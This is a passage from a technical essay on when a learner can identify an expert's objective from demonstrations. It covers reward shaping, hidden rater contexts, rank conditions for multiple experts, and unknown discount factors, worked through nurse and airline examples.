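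Computation is a separate obstacle. Expectation-maximisation can stop at a local peak even if the likelihood has a single highest point. Molinari notes that for partially identifiable models, tracing the boundary of the identified set can itself be hard.

### The objective, the context distribution and each expert's context

We can identify $\theta$ without identifying $G$ or any $c_i$. When each rater answers questions A and B once, the conditional likelihood recovers $\theta$, the difference in log-odds between the two questions, whatever the contexts. $G$ is not identifiable, because an even split of leanings and a suitable bell curve fit the answers equally well.

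The individual contexts are not identifiable either. Even if a learner knew $\theta$ and $G$ exactly and guessed the more likely reading for each rater, it would be wrong for one rater in ten. More raters would not lower this error rate, because their answers give information about $c_i$ only through $\theta$ and $G$, which the learner already knows.

More answers from the same rater would help. On questions like A, each choice of the long answer multiplies the odds that the rater is thorough-minded by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and each choice of the short answer divides them by the same number. If a rater chooses the long answer on nine of ten such questions, the odds that the rater is thorough-minded are about nine million to one. So the learner can determine $c_i$ only if expert $i$'s own records keep growing.

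Someone who needs only an average over contexts may not need to identify the contexts themselves. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) studies an expert whose actions depend on a hidden context. The recorded states and actions identify how the system moves on average over contexts, but not what the expert does in each one. When there are a few context types, even the best data identify them only up to relabelling, because swapping the names of two types does not change the data.

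### Trading the objective against the average context

Now suppose that raters answer many questions like B, and no others, so that rater $i$ always has log-odds $\theta + c_i$ of choosing the long answer. Add a number $k$ to $\theta$ and subtract $k$ from every context. Each sum stays the same:

$$(\theta + k) + (c_i - k) = \theta + c_i.$$

If $G_k$ is the distribution $G$ shifted down by $k$, then $L(\theta + k, G_k) = L(\theta, G)$ for every dataset. With enough answers per rater, the learner can find every sum $\theta + c_i$, and therefore all the differences between raters. With enough raters, it can also find the shape of $G$, but never its centre.

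Suppose the sums average 2. The long answers may be better by 2, with raters who have no leaning on average, or the short answers may be better by 1, with raters who lean towards length by 3 on average. The Bradley–Terry model also leaves a constant undetermined, but that constant cancels when two options are compared. Here the undetermined constant is part of the comparison, so it can change which answer comes out better. If all raters favour long answers, their shared preference can't be distinguished from a difference in quality.

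Contexts that multiply the objective cause a similar problem. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert $k$ a hidden trust value $\alpha_k$. The expert prefers option $i$ to option $j$ with log-odds $\alpha_k(R_i - R_j)$, where $R$ is the shared reward. An expert with zero trust guesses, and one with negative trust systematically reports the opposite of what the reward implies. Doubling all rewards and halving all trusts leaves the log-odds unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both.

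Hosseini and colleagues prove that scale, sign and an additive constant are the only ambiguities if the comparisons overlap enough. The comparisons must connect all the options, and any two experts must either have compared the same two unequal options or be linked by a chain of experts who share such comparisons. Without this overlap, a small gap in reward judged by a trustworthy expert could look the same as a large gap judged by a less trustworthy one.

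Fixing the largest trust at a size of 1 sets the scale. The sign matters more, because a machine trained on reversed rewards would do the opposite of what the reliable experts want. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones, and start training with equal trusts and all rewards at zero, so that the majority determines the sign. This gave the correct sign in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial expert, but never with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. Both signs fit the data equally well, so the mistake could not have been detected from the comparisons.

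### What a Bayesian learner concludes

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior distribution over the unknowns and updates it on the data. This always gives an answer, whether or not the unknowns are identifiable. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out that nothing in principle prevents inference without identifiability, although some uncertainty generally remains even with infinite data.

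Let $\mu$ be the mean context, and give $\theta$ and $\mu$ independent standard normal priors, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that unlimited data have shown that $\theta + \mu = 2$. To find what the learner now believes about $\theta$, write

$$\theta = \frac{(\theta + \mu) + (\theta - \mu)}{2} = 1 + \frac{\theta - \mu}{2}.$$

The difference $\theta - \mu$ has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 2. It is independent of the sum, so learning the sum does not change its distribution. The posterior for $\theta$ therefore has mean 1 and variance $2/4 = 0.5$, or a standard deviation of 0.71. A 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 2.39, so the learner cannot be confident that the long answers are better.

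The number of experts hardly matters. If the learner knows each expert's sum exactly, and contexts vary around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior standard deviation for $\theta$ with $N$ experts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N+1}{2N+1}}.$$

This is 0.82 with one expert, 0.72 with ten and 0.71 with a million.

The learner has still learned something, since its estimate of $\theta$ moved from 0 to 1 and its uncertainty fell from 1 to 0.71. But the priors alone determine how it divides the 2 between $\theta$ and $\mu$. If its prior for $\mu$ had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would put $\theta$ at 1.98, give or take 0.10. With a standard deviation of 3, it would put $\theta$ at 0.20, give or take 0.95. The data are the same in every case, so a narrow posterior is no evidence that the data identified $\theta$.

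The same thing happens in much more general models. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that in the limit the data determine only the identified set, and the prior determines how posterior probability is distributed within that set. Some Bayesians therefore report the set itself. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the posterior for the set concentrates on the true set as data accumulate. In the example, the set is the whole line $\theta + \mu = 2$, and reporting it makes clear that $\theta$ alone could take any value.

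### Restrictions that break the tie

The learner needs one reliable fact about the centre of the contexts, and it can come from several places.

- **A known mean context.** If the contexts average zero, $\theta$ is 2. Even a rough bound helps: if the mean lies between −0.5 and 0.5, $\theta$ lies between 1.5 and 2.5.
- **One expert of known context.** Suppose that one rater's records give a sum of 2.3, and the learner knows from an interview that this rater's leaning is 0.5. Then $\theta$ is 1.8, and subtracting this from the other sums gives every other rater's context too. This takes grouped data and many answers from that rater.
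- **A question that context cannot affect.** If $\theta$ measures how much better the content of the long answers is, and the contexts are leanings about length, the learner could pad the short answers to equal length and ask again. The log-odds would then be $\theta$ alone, unless the padding itself put raters off.

Setting the mean context to zero makes the calculation give a single answer, but that alone doesn't justify the assumption. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning by the economists Koopmans and Reiersøl against choosing a model in order to make the quantity of interest identifiable. A mean of zero is reasonable if, for example, the leanings come from randomly assigned instructions that push equally hard in both directions, but much less so if the raters all come from one company with one style guide.

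### The ambiguity that remains with a single expert

Demonstrations leave the objective ambiguous even with one expert and no hidden context. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this ambiguity exactly for experts who follow the softmax rule. They assume the best case, in which the learner knows the expert's policy $\pi$, the discount factor $\gamma$, the noise scale $\lambda$ and the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of every next state.

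Let $V(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$, which is the smoothed maximum over actions, $\lambda \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. The softmax rule then becomes $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Substituting for $Q$ and solving for the reward gives

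$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

The learner knows everything on the right except $V$. What makes this a real ambiguity is that *any* function $v$ will do in its place. Choose any $v$ and define $r$ by the formula. Then $r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) v(s')$ equals $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$, and the smoothed maximum of this over actions is

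$$\lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{v(s)/\lambda} = v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation that defines the value function. That equation has only one solution when $\gamma < 1$, so $v$ is the value function for this reward, and the expert's policy is $\pi$ as before.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With 5 states and 3 actions there are 15 rewards to find. The policy gives only 10 independent numbers, since the 3 probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves 5 free numbers, one for each state.

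For a case with two states, imagine a nurse who works on either the East or the West ward. Every hour she chooses to stay or to move, and she does each half the time, wherever she is. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so that $\lambda \log \pi$ is always −0.69. Choosing $v = 0$ for both wards gives a reward of −0.69 for everything. Choosing $v = 0$ for East and $v = 4$ for West gives −0.69 and −2.69 for staying and moving on East, and 1.31 and 3.31 on West. Adding 0.69 to every reward, which never changes behaviour, makes them easier to read:

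| Ward now | Choice | Flat rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | stay | 0 | 0 |
| East | move to West | 0 | −2 |
| West | stay | 0 | 2 |
| West | move to East | 0 | 4 |

With the flat rewards, the nurse doesn't care where she works. With the shaped rewards, she gains 4 for every hour that she starts on West, but loses 2 whenever she chooses to be there for the next hour. The 4 arrives an hour later, when it is worth half as much to her, so it exactly cancels the loss of 2. She therefore has no reason to prefer either choice, and behaves as she would with the flat rewards.

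Computer scientists call this *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 as a way to give a machine extra rewards during training without changing what it ends up doing. In general, one picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and adds $\Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\Phi(s')$ to the reward. Over a whole sequence of states, the additions cancel except for $\Phi(s_0)$, the number for the starting state, which no later choice can affect. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes it as inflating the reward in the current period and decreasing it in the next.

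For softmax experts in a fixed environment, two reward functions $r(s,a)$ lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and to Cao and colleagues. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the reward can also depend on the next state, one can also move reward between the possible next states without changing the policy, as long as the average stays the same. Perfect maximisers reveal still less about their reward, because a flat reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour.

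Which reward function is correct matters for predicting a nurse with a different planning horizon, though not for imitating the original nurse on the same two wards. With the flat rewards, a nurse who cares only about the present hour ($\gamma = 0$) still moves half the time. With the shaped rewards, she moves from East to West with probability 0.12 and from West to East with probability 0.88. We could therefore tell the two reward functions apart by observing her as well. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts whose circumstances are known and suitably different determine the reward up to a constant.

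Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward the learner already knows. The standard example models when a bus depot replaces its engines, and the anchor is replacement because the modeller knows what an engine costs. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and says it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Lewbel disagrees for choices over time, arguing that giving one option the same value in every period is an assumption about preferences.

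The disagreement matters in the nurse's case because a learner that assumed staying is worth 0 on both wards would recover the flat rewards, even if the shaped rewards were the true ones. It would then predict her behaviour perfectly but get her short-sighted colleague's wrong.

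## Experts who act in known but different circumstances

Instead of assuming an anchor action, a learner can remove the ambiguity with data from a second expert who has the same reward but a different planning horizon or environment, as long as the learner knows the difference. Known circumstances are a useful best case, because a learner that cannot recover the objective when it knows the experts' circumstances also cannot do so when they are hidden.

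### Equating two expressions for the reward

Let expert $i$ have discount factor $\gamma_i$, transition probabilities $T^i$, policy $\pi^i$ and value function $v^i$. The formula for a single expert holds for both experts, and the reward on the left is the same:

$$\begin{aligned} r(s,a) &= \lambda \log \pi^1(a \mid s) + v^1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T^1(s' \mid s,a)\, v^1(s') \\ &= \lambda \log \pi^2(a \mid s) + v^2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T^2(s' \mid s,a)\, v^2(s'). \end{aligned}$$

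Moving everything the learner knows to the right gives

$$\Big[v^1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T^1(s' \mid s,a)\, v^1(s')\Big] - \Big[v^2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T^2(s' \mid s,a)\, v^2(s')\Big] = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^2(a \mid s)}{\pi^1(a \mid s)}.$$

This is a set of linear equations, one for each state and action, in $2|S|$ unknowns, where $|S|$ is the number of states. A learner that solves them for $v^1$ can then compute the reward from the first formula.

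One unknown always survives. Adding $k/(1-\gamma_1)$ to every $v^1(s)$ and $k/(1-\gamma_2)$ to every $v^2(s)$ changes nothing on the left, and only adds $k$ to every reward. The learner needs this to be the only freedom. Cao and colleagues call the two decision problems *value-distinguishing* if the equations

$$w(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T^1(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T^2(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

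have no solution except constant functions. Each side is a shaping term that one of the experts would not react to, so the condition rules out any change to the reward that both experts would ignore, apart from a constant. Under this condition, they prove, either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant or no reward fits both.

It is hard to see by inspection whether a given pair of problems meets the condition. Rolland and colleagues turned it into something a computer can check. Write $T^i_a$ for the matrix whose rows give the next-state probabilities under action $a$, and stack the equations for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

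$$\operatorname{rank} \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

The rank is the number of linearly independent equations, and the minus sign in front of the second expert's block does not affect it. Each further expert adds $|S|$ unknowns, along with equations that set that expert's expression for the reward equal to the first expert's. The rank must be $3|S|-1$ with three experts and $N|S|-1$ with $N$ experts.

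### Two nurses

In the earlier example, the nurse with $\gamma = 0.5$ moves between the East and West wards half the time, and her colleague has $\gamma = 0$. Suppose the colleague moves with probability 0.12 when she is on East and 0.88 when she is on West. As before, $\lambda = 1$.

The colleague ignores the future, so her log-odds of moving equal the reward for moving minus the reward for staying. This difference is $\log(0.12/0.88) \approx -2$ on East and $+2$ on West. We cannot infer from her choices how the wards compare with each other.

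For that the learner needs the first nurse. Her $\log \pi$ is the same for every choice, so it cancels:

$$r(\text{East, move}) - r(\text{East, stay}) = \big[v(E) - \tfrac12 v(W)\big] - \big[v(E) - \tfrac12 v(E)\big] = \tfrac12 \big[v(E) - v(W)\big].$$

This has to equal −2, so $v(W) = v(E) + 4$. Setting $v(E) = 0$ and adding 0.69 to everything gives the shaped rewards from the table above. If the colleague had also moved half the time, the same steps would have given $v(W) = v(E)$ and the flat rewards.

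The West ward provides a check. There the equation is $\tfrac12[v(W) - v(E)] = 2$, which agrees. It need not have done: if the colleague had left West only half the time, the two equations would contradict each other, and the learner would know that no single reward explains both nurses. In matrix form, with rows for staying on East, staying on West, moving from East and moving from West, the example is

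$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row is the sum of the first two minus the third, so the rank is 3, which is $2|S| - 1$.

A different environment would work as well as a different horizon. Suppose the second nurse also has $\gamma = 0.5$, but her hospital grants only half of all requests to move. With the shaped rewards, she would ask to leave East 34% of the time and West 66% of the time. With the flat rewards, both figures would be 50%.

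Rolland and colleagues show that the condition is simpler when only the discount factors differ. The stacked differences $T_{a_1} - T_{a_2}, \dots, T_{a_1} - T_{a_{|A|}}$ must have rank $|S| - 1$. This means that for any quantity that varies between states, the choice of action must change its expected next value in at least one state. For example, if a manager assigned wards by lottery regardless of what the nurses asked for, the nurses' horizons would not affect their choices, and watching nurses with a dozen different horizons would be no better than watching one.

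A single expert can sometimes take the place of two. A nurse with nothing at stake after her contract ends makes the same choices in its last hour as the colleague with $\gamma = 0$. Cao and colleagues prove that an expert with a deadline can reveal, up to a constant, a reward that doesn't change over time, if the learner knows what the final state is worth to her and her actions can lead to sufficiently varied paths. For the two wards, her policy over the last two hours is enough. The learner needs to observe the end of many contracts, because each contract provides only one example of these hours.

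### Weather

Suppose the nurse's state also includes the weather, and she loses $b$ in every rainy hour, wherever she is and whatever she does. It rains equally often under every policy, so $b$ lowers the value of all policies by the same amount and never affects her choices. This is true for every horizon and every rule about moving wards, so adding more nurses does not help identify $b$, even if they live in different climates.

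Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes any *exogenous* variable, no number of experts identifies the reward up to a constant. A variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the actions or the rest of the state. The reward can't be identified because adding a different constant to it for each value of the variable doesn't change the experts' behavior. The learner can still find out whether rain makes West more attractive than East, but not whether nurses mind rain itself.

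Exogenous variables are common. Demand, share prices and flu seasons are all nearly exogenous, at least for a single small actor. So for many realistic problems, full identification is impossible even when the contexts are known.

Restricting the form of the reward can help the learner identify it. Suppose the learner knows that $r(s,a) = w^\top f(s,a)$, where $f$ lists $d$ known, linearly independent features and only the weights $w$ are unknown. The rank test then applies to a larger matrix that includes the features. If some combination of the features is a nonzero constant, the required rank is $2|S| + d - 1$. Otherwise, a rank of $2|S| + d$ determines the reward exactly, including its additive constant. The learner avoids the weather problem if the features cannot represent a pure dislike of rain, but only by assuming that nurses don't mind rain.

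### Using an unidentified reward somewhere new

Someone who only wants to predict what nurses at another hospital will do may not need $b$, because if nobody there controls the weather either, every value of $b$ leads to the same best policy. But if the new hospital lets nurses choose their hours after seeing the forecast, $b$ matters, and the old data contain no information about it.

The general test compares two matrices. Let $A_{12}$ be the matrix for the two observed experts, and $A_{123}$ the one that also includes an imaginary expert in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the first two experts gives an optimal policy in the new environment if and only if

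$$\operatorname{rank} A_{12} = \operatorname{rank} A_{123} - |S|.$$

The third expert adds $|S|$ unknowns, which are the values of her own value function. The equality holds when her equations would determine those unknowns but add no information about the reward. If they would add some, then there is a reward that fits the first two experts but gives a worse policy in the new environment.

When experts share one environment and differ only in their known discount factors, the learner can use two of them to predict an expert with any third discount factor if one action *commutes* with all the others. Two actions commute if their order does not affect where the expert is likely to end up. An action that always leaves the state unchanged commutes with every other action, so any environment with such an action meets the condition. Without a commuting action, the result can fail. In a three-state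 counterexample, a third expert would reveal one more number about the reward.

Rolland and colleagues tested the conditions in four simulated settings:

| Setting | States | How the experts differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transition probabilities, 5 actions | 18 | Transition probabilities | Rank 35 in all 100 runs, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant |
| Grid with four moves | 100 | Chance of a random step (0.2 or 0.4), or only the discount factor | Reward recovered up to a constant both ways |
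| Grid with changing wind | 400 | How often the wind blows each way | Reward never identifiable, but four experts suffice for other wind distributions |
| Firm choosing its investment | 400 | Size of productivity shocks (0.02 or 0.04) | Rank 552 instead of 799, but the policy transfers to shocks of 0.6 |

In the last two settings the wind and the productivity shock are exogenous. The paper conjectures that four experts are enough on the windy grid because of the number of values the wind can take. For the firm, 800 unknowns and a rank of 552 leave 248 free numbers. The shock accounts for only 20 of these, one for each of its possible values. The other 228 presumably remain because the firm's capital builds up in the same way in both environments. When the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the rank was 803, or $2 \times 400 + 3$, and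 the learner recovered the weights exactly.

These experiments confirm the algebra. They do not show how much data a learner would need, because the algorithm received the experts' exact policies.

### A sufficient rank can still be useless

Suppose the two nurses have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.49. The rank is still 3, but the second nurse would choose West 49% of the time under the shaped rewards and 50% of the time under the flat ones. It would take about 10,000 recorded choices for that gap to equal two standard errors.

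Errors in the transition probabilities are also a problem, because almost any small error can make a deficient matrix pass the test. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated matrices. It requires the second-smallest *singular value*, which measures how strongly the equations constrain the weakest direction, to exceed $\epsilon \sqrt{2|A|}\, \max(\gamma_1, \gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each matrix.

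The learned reward can even be backwards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two experts who have $\gamma = 0.9$ and earn 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first expert's environment and a tiny effect in the second's. The rank condition holds however tiny the effect is. Yet both experts act almost at random, so the *negated* reward, which makes the good state bad, fits them almost perfectly. In an environment where it can choose to stay in the good state, a machine with the negated reward would stay 36% of the time, while an expert would stay 66%.

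They propose measuring the angle between the two experts' ambiguities instead of using a yes-or-no test. Each expert leaves a flat set of possible rewards, like a line on a map, and the true reward is where the lines cross. If the lines are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. Their bound on the loss in a new environment is inversely proportional to $\sin^2(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the relevant angle, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. In their grid experiments, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The recovered reward transferred better when the winds were stronger, which made the two environments differ more.

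A learner that can choose where to watch the expert should look for such differences. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that first cycles through the available environments and then repeatedly picks the one that is expected to give the most new information. They prove that the loss across these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Some loss can remain in other environments, however long the learner watches, if they depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

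In their test with 100 random mazes, the algorithm without the initial cycling needed 20 demonstrations to match what plain cycling achieved with 100. The proof does not cover this version, which was the fastest. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same, which is hard to learn from an expert who heads straight for a goal.

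They also tried ten randomly generated environments that differed unevenly from one another, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. The loss was 0.126 for active choice without the initial cycling, 0.196 for plain cycling and 0.244 for a reward learned in one fixed environment. Copying the expert's behaviour from one environment gave a loss of 0.200, lower than learning a reward there. An inferred reward doesn't help in new environments if the demonstrations leave undetermined the parts of it that matter there.

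### When the circumstances include other people

An expert's environment often includes other decision-makers. For example, an airline considering a new route cares whether a rival will fly it too, but must decide before it knows. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, ask which differences between markets would reveal the airline's payoffs. Markets can differ in the rules that govern how they develop or in the rival's habits.

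Neither kind can replace the other. Different rules separate present profit from future value, as with the nurses. But the airline's choices reflect only its average payoff over what the rival might do, and new rules do not reveal what lies behind that average. Different rival habits do, but they leave the shaping ambiguity in place if payoffs are unrestricted. With $M$ states and $K$ independent ways in which the rivals' actions can affect payoffs, the learner needs to observe at least

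$$\left\lceil \frac{MK - 1}{M - 1} \right\rceil$$

different patterns of rival behaviour. With two states and one rival who is either in or out, that makes three patterns, together with two sets of rules. Five rivals whose effects can combine in any way require 33 patterns if there are enough states, but only seven if their effects simply add up.

Here too, meeting the count guarantees little. Rivals who enter with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 meet it, but Liu and Lin prove that no choice of rules can compensate for such similar behaviour. If the differences in rival behaviour shrink to a tenth of their size, the learner needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of one rival, and about 10,000 times as much to measure an effect that depends on two rivals jointly.

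Real data can fall well short of this. Liu and Lin examined American Airlines' entry decisions on 241 US routes, where its rival Southwest was active 95.4% of the time. Even the most precisely estimated effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had a confidence interval 52.7 log-odds units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

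All these results also require the learner to know which behaviour belongs to which circumstances. Liu and Lin point out that if markets of several hidden types are mixed together, the average behaviour need not be what any single type would do. The same is true of the two nurses. If both work the same number of hours and the learner pools their records, it will see moves from East 26% of the time and from West 57% of the time. No nurse with the true rewards behaves like that, whatever her horizon. A learner that assumes one nurse with $\gamma = 0.5$ will still find incorrect rewards that fit the pooled records perfectly.

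## Experts whose planning horizons are unknown

In the previous section, the learner was given the two nurses' discount factors, 0.5 and 0. Hospitals do not record how far ahead their nurses plan. Yao and colleagues study the case where the learner has to infer both the reward that all the experts share and each expert's own discount factor $\gamma_i$. The learner is given which policy belongs to which expert. The theory also assumes that each policy is known exactly, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward comes from a lack of identifiability rather than a shortage of data.

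The two nurses show the difficulty. Under their true rewards, the shaped ones, choosing West for the next hour brings $B = -2$ now and $A = 4$ an hour later, and the choices after that are the same on both wards. So the log-odds that nurse $i$ chooses West are

$$\ell_i = B + \gamma_i A.$$

This gives 0 for the first nurse and −2 for her colleague, as before. But a learner who knows only the log-odds can pick any two different discount factors and solve for $A$ and $B$:

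| $\gamma$ of first nurse | $\gamma$ of colleague | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0 (true) | 4 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 20 | −18 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −5 | 2 |

All three rows fit the nurses' behaviour perfectly. In the last row the colleague is the more patient of the two, and starting an hour on West is a burden instead of a bonus.

### Perfect maximisers

For experts who always take the best action, the classic method is Ng and Russell's linear programming approach from 2000. It finds a reward that makes the expert's action at least as good as every alternative in every state. Many rewards do this, so the program picks the one that maximizes the total gap in value between the expert's action and the next best, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards.

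The obvious extension is to add up the gaps of all the experts and search over their discount factors as well. Yao and colleagues show how this fails in a toy domain where experts choose between three routes from a start state:

- The first leads straight to a final state worth 10, and succeeds with probability 0.95.
- The second leads to a state worth 6 with probability 0.9, and from there to the final state.
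- The third leads to a state worth 7 with probability 0.6, and from there to the final state.

An expert whose attempt fails stays at the start and tries again. Experts with a discount factor below about 0.43 take the first route, those between about 0.43 and about 0.88 take the second, and those above about 0.88 take the third.

Given one expert of each kind, the extended program assigned them discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. But two maximisers with the same reward and discount factor can differ only where they are indifferent, so this solution does not explain why the last two experts took different routes. Adding up the gaps allows such a solution because a large gap for one expert can make up for having none between the other two. The program also gave the two intermediate states no reward.

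The replacement, MPLP-IRL, works on two levels:

1. The outer level proposes a discount factor for each expert.
2. A linear program finds out where each expert's action can be strictly better than an alternative. If it cannot separate two experts in any state, the algorithm rejects the proposal.
3. A second linear program finds the reward that makes the *smallest* of these gaps as large as possible, minus the penalty, while keeping every expert's policy optimal. The result is the proposal's score.
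4. *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far, chooses the next proposal. After a fixed number of rounds the algorithm returns the best one.

With three experts, trying every combination in steps of 0.01 would require about a million proposals. Bayesian optimisation found the best score in the toy domain within 100 proposals.

However, no algorithm can recover the exact discount factors of perfect maximisers. Even if we know the true reward and see an expert take the first route, we learn only that the expert's discount factor is below about 0.43. The preference for large gaps is a convention for choosing one of the answers that fit, and it provides no evidence that the chosen answer is correct.

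### Softmax experts

Softmax experts reveal more, because how often they make each choice is informative. The natural method for them is maximum likelihood, and Yao and colleagues analyse a form of it that weights the log-probability of the action at step $t$ by $\gamma_i^t$. The weights cause no problem when $\gamma_i$ is known, but when the learner also chooses $\gamma_i$, lowering it can improve the total simply by giving later actions less weight, because log-probabilities are negative.

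For the first nurse, for example, suppose that the learner already has the true rewards. At the true discount factor of 0.5, the model correctly predicts that she chooses West half the time. Every hour contributes $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, and the weighted total is $-0.69/(1-0.5) = -1.39$. At a discount factor of 0, the model predicts that she chooses West only 12% of the time. This is badly wrong, but only the first hour counts, so the total is −1.13, which is a better score than the true discount factor gets.

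Yao and colleagues prove that the maximum of this weighted likelihood need not reproduce the experts' policies. The weights cause this problem. An ordinary likelihood counts every action equally, which gives −0.69 per choice for the true factor and −1.13 for the wrong one. With unlimited data and a correct model, its maximum always reproduces the policies. But all three rows of the table reproduce them, so the ordinary likelihood is the same for each row and cannot be used to choose between them.

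Their algorithm for softmax experts, MPMCE-IRL, closes the loophole by holding the discount factors fixed while it fits the reward. The outer level again proposes a set of discount factors. The inner level fits a reward by maximum likelihood, then compares the discounted reward the fitted policies would earn with what the experts' own policies would earn. If the mismatch exceeds a tolerance, the proposal's score is the negative of the mismatch. Otherwise, the score is the total discounted entropy of the policies, a measure of how random they are. Bayesian optimisation then chooses the next proposal.

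As a side effect, this score makes the algorithm favour long horizons among the proposals that pass the check, because the same random behaviour has a larger discounted entropy when the discount factor is higher.

### No reward, or one that may be wrong

What does a guess at the discount factors imply about the reward? Yao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state that the expert reaches. The formula for a softmax expert then becomes

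$$\lambda \log \pi_i(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big[r(s') + \gamma_i v_i(s')\big] - v_i(s).$$

Once the learner has guessed every $\gamma_i$, these equations are linear in the reward and the value functions. With $N$ experts there are $N|S||A|$ equations in $(N+1)|S|$ unknowns. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of coefficients and $b$ the column of left-hand sides. Their Proposition 2 distinguishes two cases:

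- If adding $b$ to $\Phi$ as an extra column raises the rank, no reward fits, and the guess is wrong.
- If the rank stays the same and equals $(N+1)|S| - 1$, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant.

The second case does not confirm the guess. Each row of the nurses' table has its own unique reward, and only one of these rewards is true. Rolland and colleagues' rank condition is enough when the discount factors are known, because the true reward is then certain to be among the solutions. Liu and Lin note that in games, too, comparing ranks is no longer enough to determine what is identifiable when the discount factor is unknown.

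Yao and colleagues argue that more experts should help, since each one adds more equations than unknowns. Counting log-odds is clearer, because many of those equations only determine the value functions. Each expert's policy supplies $|S|(|A|-1)$ log-odds. If the reward can depend on both state and action, the unknowns are $|S||A| - 1$ rewards and $N$ discount factors. For the nurses, that makes $2N$ log-odds and $N + 3$ unknowns. The two counts are equal with three nurses, while ten nurses give 20 log-odds and 13 unknowns.

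Even so, data from ten nurses do not identify the reward. Each nurse has the same log-odds of choosing West whichever ward she is on, so the second figure checks the model but gives no information about her horizon. Each nurse therefore adds one equation, $\ell_i = B + \gamma_i A$, and one new unknown, her discount factor $\gamma_i$, so the data never determine $A$ and $B$.

Adding a third nurse rules out most guesses. Suppose she has a discount factor of 0.75, and so chooses West 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). No reward fits the guess (0.5, 0, 0.8), but (0.4, 0.2, 0.5) fits perfectly with $A = 10$ and $B = -4$. In general, any guesses $\gamma_i' = a + b\gamma_i$ that stay between 0 and 1 will fit if $b$ is not zero. The learner can find out that the gap between the first two nurses is twice the gap between the first and the third, but not how large either gap is, or even whether the second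 or the third nurse is the most patient.

If the learner knows the mean and standard deviation of nurses' discount factors, it can determine $a$ and $b$ from many nurses' data, except that the scale may be reversed. A lopsided distribution would rule out the reversal, as would knowing which of two nurses is more patient.

The equations are not jointly linear in the discount factors and the reward, so they can have several separate solutions even when the log-odds are independent and outnumber the unknowns.

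### What the experiments found

Yao and colleagues ran simulations in three domains, each with three softmax experts. The domains were the toy domain, a grid with a small reward nearby and a large one far away, and a grid where the path to a reward leads past a cliff. They applied the rank test to every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and in each domain only the true combination fitted.

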